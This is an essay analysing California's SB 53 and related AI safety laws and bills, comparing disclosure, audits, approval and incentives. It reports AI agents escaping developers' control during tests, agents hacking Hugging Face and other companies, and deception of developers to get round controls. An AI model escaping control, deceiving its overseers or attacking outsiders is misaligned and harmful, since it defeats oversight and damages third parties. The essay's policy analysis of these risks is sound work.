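Nobody in government decides whether a framework is good enough. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company uses national and international standards, but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about it. A company can therefore lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. For example, the promise "we test models for dangerous abilities" is almost impossible to violate, while "we run these five tests before staff use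 a model, and stop if it passes any of them" is much more useful but easy to violate.

Lawmakers weakened California's AI safety bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The July 2025 draft kept a weaker form of SB 1047's shutdown rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a company would only have had to disclose whether it could shut a model down.

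Lawmakers also made the scope harder to update. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust the threshold for coverage. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* notes that the final version only lets the state's technology department recommend a new definition, which the legislature would then have to pass. This is a weakness because the amount of computing power is a less reliable guide each year to what a model can do.

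### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach from the 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues. Companies know most about their own models, so the government trusts them to design their own precautions. In return, they have to disclose the evidence for those precautions so that others can check it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) examine how California should implement SB 53. They present the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. It postpones the hardest decisions and produces information for the people who will have to make them. The study concentrates on details the state still has to settle, including how specific a framework must be and how officials should sort serious incident reports from minor ones. The researchers expect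 these early choices to shape California's policy for years.

So far, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials can compare a company's reports with its public statements and complaints from its staff, but the law gives them no right to enter the company, test a model or appoint someone else to do so. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and that the government may be receiving too little information about serious incidents. They call the law a "critical first step" and want further steps to follow.

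The study discloses that one of its writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but some now work for companies that the law covers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with wording close to California's. The new wording removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

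The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also creates an office to oversee developers, housed in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Placing the office there may matter more than the shorter deadline, since in other industries inspection came sooner where an agency already had staff and some right of access. Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

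The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, though companies that released their models before then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

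A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and in many cases to let outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

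The EU also set minimum standards before its regulators had the power to check them. The European Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year they applied. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, restrict a model's sale and impose fines.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
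|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Much the same | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft |
| Who judges the framework | Nobody in government | A new state office oversees developers | The EU's AI Office |
| What the government sees | Published documents, summaries and incident reports | Published documents and incident reports | Any documents it demands, and the model itself |
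| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's law allows much larger fines than California's. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to €600 million under the EU's law. Under the compliance condition, even a 5% chance of paying that would outweigh savings of up to €30 million, enough to cover a serious testing programme. A 5% chance of a single $1 million fine in California would outweigh savings of only $50,000.

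The EU's law applies to models on the European market. Its preamble exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Signatories to the code have to consider risks before release, but a research model that never leaves a laboratory in California may still fall outside the act. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well it will use them.

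### The first year of SB 53

Companies published frameworks to comply with SB 53. Much less is public about the incident reports, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework then required safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

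OpenAI's reading may have been sincere. But the dispute was about what the company had meant by a sentence that it wrote and could later revise, and that no official had approved beforehand. A clear standard set by the state would at least have let both sides argue about the same text.

The break-ins of summer 2026 were a harder test, and they exposed a problem with how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) lists four kinds:

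- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test, in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The last category, deception, is closest, but it has an exception for tests, and the attack began during one. A lawyer could answer that the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and that this test measured hacking skill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of the bill meant to strengthen SB 53, says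 it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold.

The order that Newsom signed in September to start strengthening SB 53 cites "revelations" about AI agents hacking other companies. Much of what the public knew about those events came from the companies' voluntary statements. The law's own reporting system doesn't seem to have been the main source of the evidence that changed the state's policy, which counts somewhat against the theory that a disclosure law will supply the evidence for later rules. The law may still have helped in less visible ways, for example by encouraging staff to speak up.

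### California's suit against OpenAI

California then turned to much older laws that apply to any business. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance.

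According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that AI agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. These are a plaintiff's figures, and OpenAI may have counted incidents differently or thought the others too minor to announce. If the figures are roughly right, people who relied on the company's announcements knew of only about a third of the incidents. The attorney general learned of the rest within weeks of opening an investigation.

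California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders the state is seeking may matter most. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to force the company to change how it operates.

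OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The second point is quite a good argument for a general rule, though a weak defence for OpenAI, because if California wins, a judge may impose precautions on one company while its rivals carry on as before.

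### Certifying the people who check

California had already begun to create a supply of qualified inspectors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the audit bills among those Governor Newsom had signed by mid-September.

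AB 1405 may also ease the conflict between secrecy and oversight that arose over METR's report on Anthropic. A 2025 analysis for the state Senate, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, describes an earlier version that required auditors to keep clients' information confidential but let them share it if a state or federal regulator made an official inquiry. Such a rule could let the government learn about a company's methods without revealing them to competitors.

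On 18 September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which set deadlines for putting both laws into practice. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The order also told the agency to report by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- making large frontier developers accept verification organisations on site
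- having outsiders verify the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would check regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of the summer.

These questions mostly concern the "verify" half of the policy, but the answers went beyond verification. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. Outsiders would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

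The governor vetoed SB 1047 because he wanted more evidence, but he later supported a plan that was in some ways stricter. By then the evidence was considerably stronger, but the state was still months from certifying its first verifier. Whoever writes the baseline standards will need expertise that no state agency has yet demonstrated. In October, Khari Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that lawmakers who want mandatory AI audits were still learning about the pitfalls.

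### AB 1: required checks

On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced several bills based partly on these recommendations. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
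| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in danger |
| Internal use of a model | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state | The developer must assess catastrophic risk first |
| Outside checks | None required | Embedded evaluators, whom the state assigns |
| Emergency powers | None | The state can order a company to contain an incident or disclose information |

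AB 1's test for a large developer is a clear improvement on SB 53's revenue test, because the danger from a company's internal practices depends on what it builds rather than how much it sells. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year training advanced models and sold nothing would not need a safety framework under SB 53, but it would face the full set of duties under AB 1.

Having the state assign the evaluators, as AB 1 would, also matters a good deal. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest included random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. AB 1 will probably need similar protections, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company, or whose work nobody repeats, may still be lenient.

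In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, provided that lawmakers fix some technical faults, and thinks the bill brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. He adds that AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that speeding up its own research is neither an incident nor a harm.

If the legislature passes AB 1 in 2027 without an urgency clause, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the state's verifiers and auditor register should exist. Evaluators would arrive more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. The gap between America's first reporting law after Bhopal and its first accident-prevention rule was longer, at six years, but frontier models change much faster than chemical plants.

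### SB 27: limits on speed

State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how companies use their computing power. Frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing the technology, and independent evaluators would verify the figures, according to Lexie White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

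The Office of Emergency Services could then set limits, which Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists as caps on computing power, a minimum share for reducing risks, and delays before staff use a model that automates AI research. Before setting any limit, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

The design resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. It relies on regulators being able to observe large computing clusters, which use electricity, cost billions and leave records. Establishing the purpose of a particular computation is much harder. A team that trains a model to find flaws in other models' code might call the work safety research, even though the same model could then speed up the company's next product. If the rules set a minimum share for safety and a cap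 on development, companies will have a strong incentive to label such work as safety research.

A percentage cap also lets a company do more research as it adds chips to serve customers, which a company with few customers cannot do. If the cap is 30% of computing power, a company with one million chips can use 300,000 for research. If it doubles its fleet to serve more customers, it can use 600,000. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee who likes other parts of the bill has doubts about caps of this kind. An absolute limit would avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide what it should be.

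Mowshowitz supports SB 27 anyway. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks that AI could start improving itself within a year and that waiting is more dangerous. His argument depends on that forecast. If it is right, a mistaken limit would sacrifice some progress, but the mistake of having no limit could be impossible to correct. If self-improvement is a decade away, California would have time to collect the monthly reports first and set limits once it understood them, since the reporting duty doesn't depend on the caps.

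KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would go even further, with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly endorsed one or both. The legislature will begin work in earnest on 4 January 2027, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any bills it passes.

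### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law sets comparable rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

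The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft backed by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against government standards before staff or customers could use them. The government could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, which would plainly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

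Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI. However, a new agency might need about that long to hire evaluators and write standards, and a shorter deadline could produce rules that nobody is ready to check. Registration and incident reporting need far less preparation, so Congress could bring them into force sooner.

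A June 2026 draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The December proposals all leave stronger state laws in place. This makes it possible to keep learning from California and New York, but companies may have to satisfy several regulators at once.

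Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit it, so lawmakers should be careful about treating a developer's support for regulation as support for a demanding law.

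The executive branch has been acting without a statute. A White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of a transparency-first approach want governments to collect information before they set detailed standards. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, took this position in *Regulating the Frontier* in October 2026. The approach appeals mainly because officials don't need to know in advance which tests reveal a dangerous model. If nobody knows that yet, a law that requires particular tests may lock in poor ones. A disclosure rule is cheaper to follow and easier to amend, and it can show which companies'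 methods work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, disagrees. It wants the government to set binding standards and independent auditors to check compliance, because under voluntary disclosure each company decides how much to reveal. The gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80 acknowledged ones considerably strengthens this argument.

A better disclosure rule might have closed this gap. SB 53 arguably defined incidents too narrowly, and a better definition, a 24-hour deadline and larger fines might have brought all 80 to the state's attention without any rule about how companies should run their tests. Better disclosure rules would probably help less with practices that produce no incident, such as a safety review that managers cut short. A company can describe its reviews truthfully and still do them badly, and readers of the description will not find out.

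The best objection to binding standards is that a government without expertise will probably ask the leading developers what they already do and write that into law. This would change nothing at those developers and may burden their smaller competitors. Meat inspection in the United States had a related weakness, since inspectors visited every plant but often couldn't evaluate its safety plan.

Evaluators are scarce as well. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, and so does Apollo's at OpenAI. If a law covered ten developers and each needed a team of that size, the evaluations would require 60 people with rare skills, whom the developers would also like to hire.

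Neither objection counts against binding standards that require little technical judgement. For example, a company could be required to assess a model before staff use it, keep the original results, test dangerous abilities only on computers cut off from the internet, and be able to shut the model down. An evaluator could check most of these without settling how dangerous the model is. Anthropic began cutting its own tests off from the live internet after the break-ins, so at least one such precaution is practical. There is little reason to delay these requirements until the science improves.

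### Approval before use

An approval system goes further than a baseline because the company may not proceed until it has convinced a regulator. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell identify four ways in which this model fits frontier AI poorly.

First, the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can retrain an AI model or give it new tools the week after approval. Second, nobody can list the possible harms or estimate how likely they are, so it is unclear what a trial should measure. Third, a drug trial mostly endangers the people who take the drug, but an AI model under test can harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. Finally, several companies may share responsibility, because one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the result.

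Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems. This supports starting with lighter rules, but it does not address the concern that a disaster could happen before stricter ones are in place.

Supporters of approval rightly point out that when the company bears the burden of proof, a regulator who is uncertain about a product can delay it instead of letting it through. Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide without knowing that it was dangerous. But no developer can prove that a frontier model is safe, so a cautious regulator could delay nearly everything.

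Approval also works best where a regulator can easily tell whether a firm has gone ahead without permission. A chatbot's release is public, but a company could start using a model internally, out of public view, months before it applies for a licence. The SAFE AI Act addresses this in principle by requiring tests before internal use, and its evaluators would already be on site. MONITOR's licence applies to release, so a company could be free to use an unlicensed model for its own research, which may pose some of the greatest dangers.

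If the federal government is already deciding informally which models may go on sale, the choice may be between an approval system with published criteria and one without. A statute could at least give companies a way to appeal and require officials to tell the public what they had checked.

### Rewards instead of requirements

A government can also reward companies that agree to checks. It might buy AI services only from developers with a certified safety programme, or protect certified developers from some lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 would have helped a certified developer defend itself in court if its model caused an injury, but the legislature removed that part before passing the bill.

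Rewards have one advantage over requirements when practices are hidden. The government has to catch companies that break a requirement, but a company that wants a reward has to prove that it qualifies, which gives it a reason to open its files. Certification should also cost careful companies less than careless ones, which would help buyers tell them apart.

Certification works only if the certifier can tell careful companies from careless ones. Responsible Care is a discouraging precedent because it attracted the dirtier chemical companies and certification brought no clear improvement.

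Protection from lawsuits also has a drawback. Suppose a developer expects to pay an average of $30 million a year in damages, and certification would remove that risk. The company would spend up to $30 million a year to get certified, but it would lose an equal financial incentive to prevent accidents. The public would be safer only if the certifier's judgment led to better precautions than the threat of lawsuits would. Government contracts avoid this problem because they add a reward without removing an existing incentive. But they mainly motivate companies that want government business, and a developer that expects to make far more money by being first to build a self-improving model may go without them.
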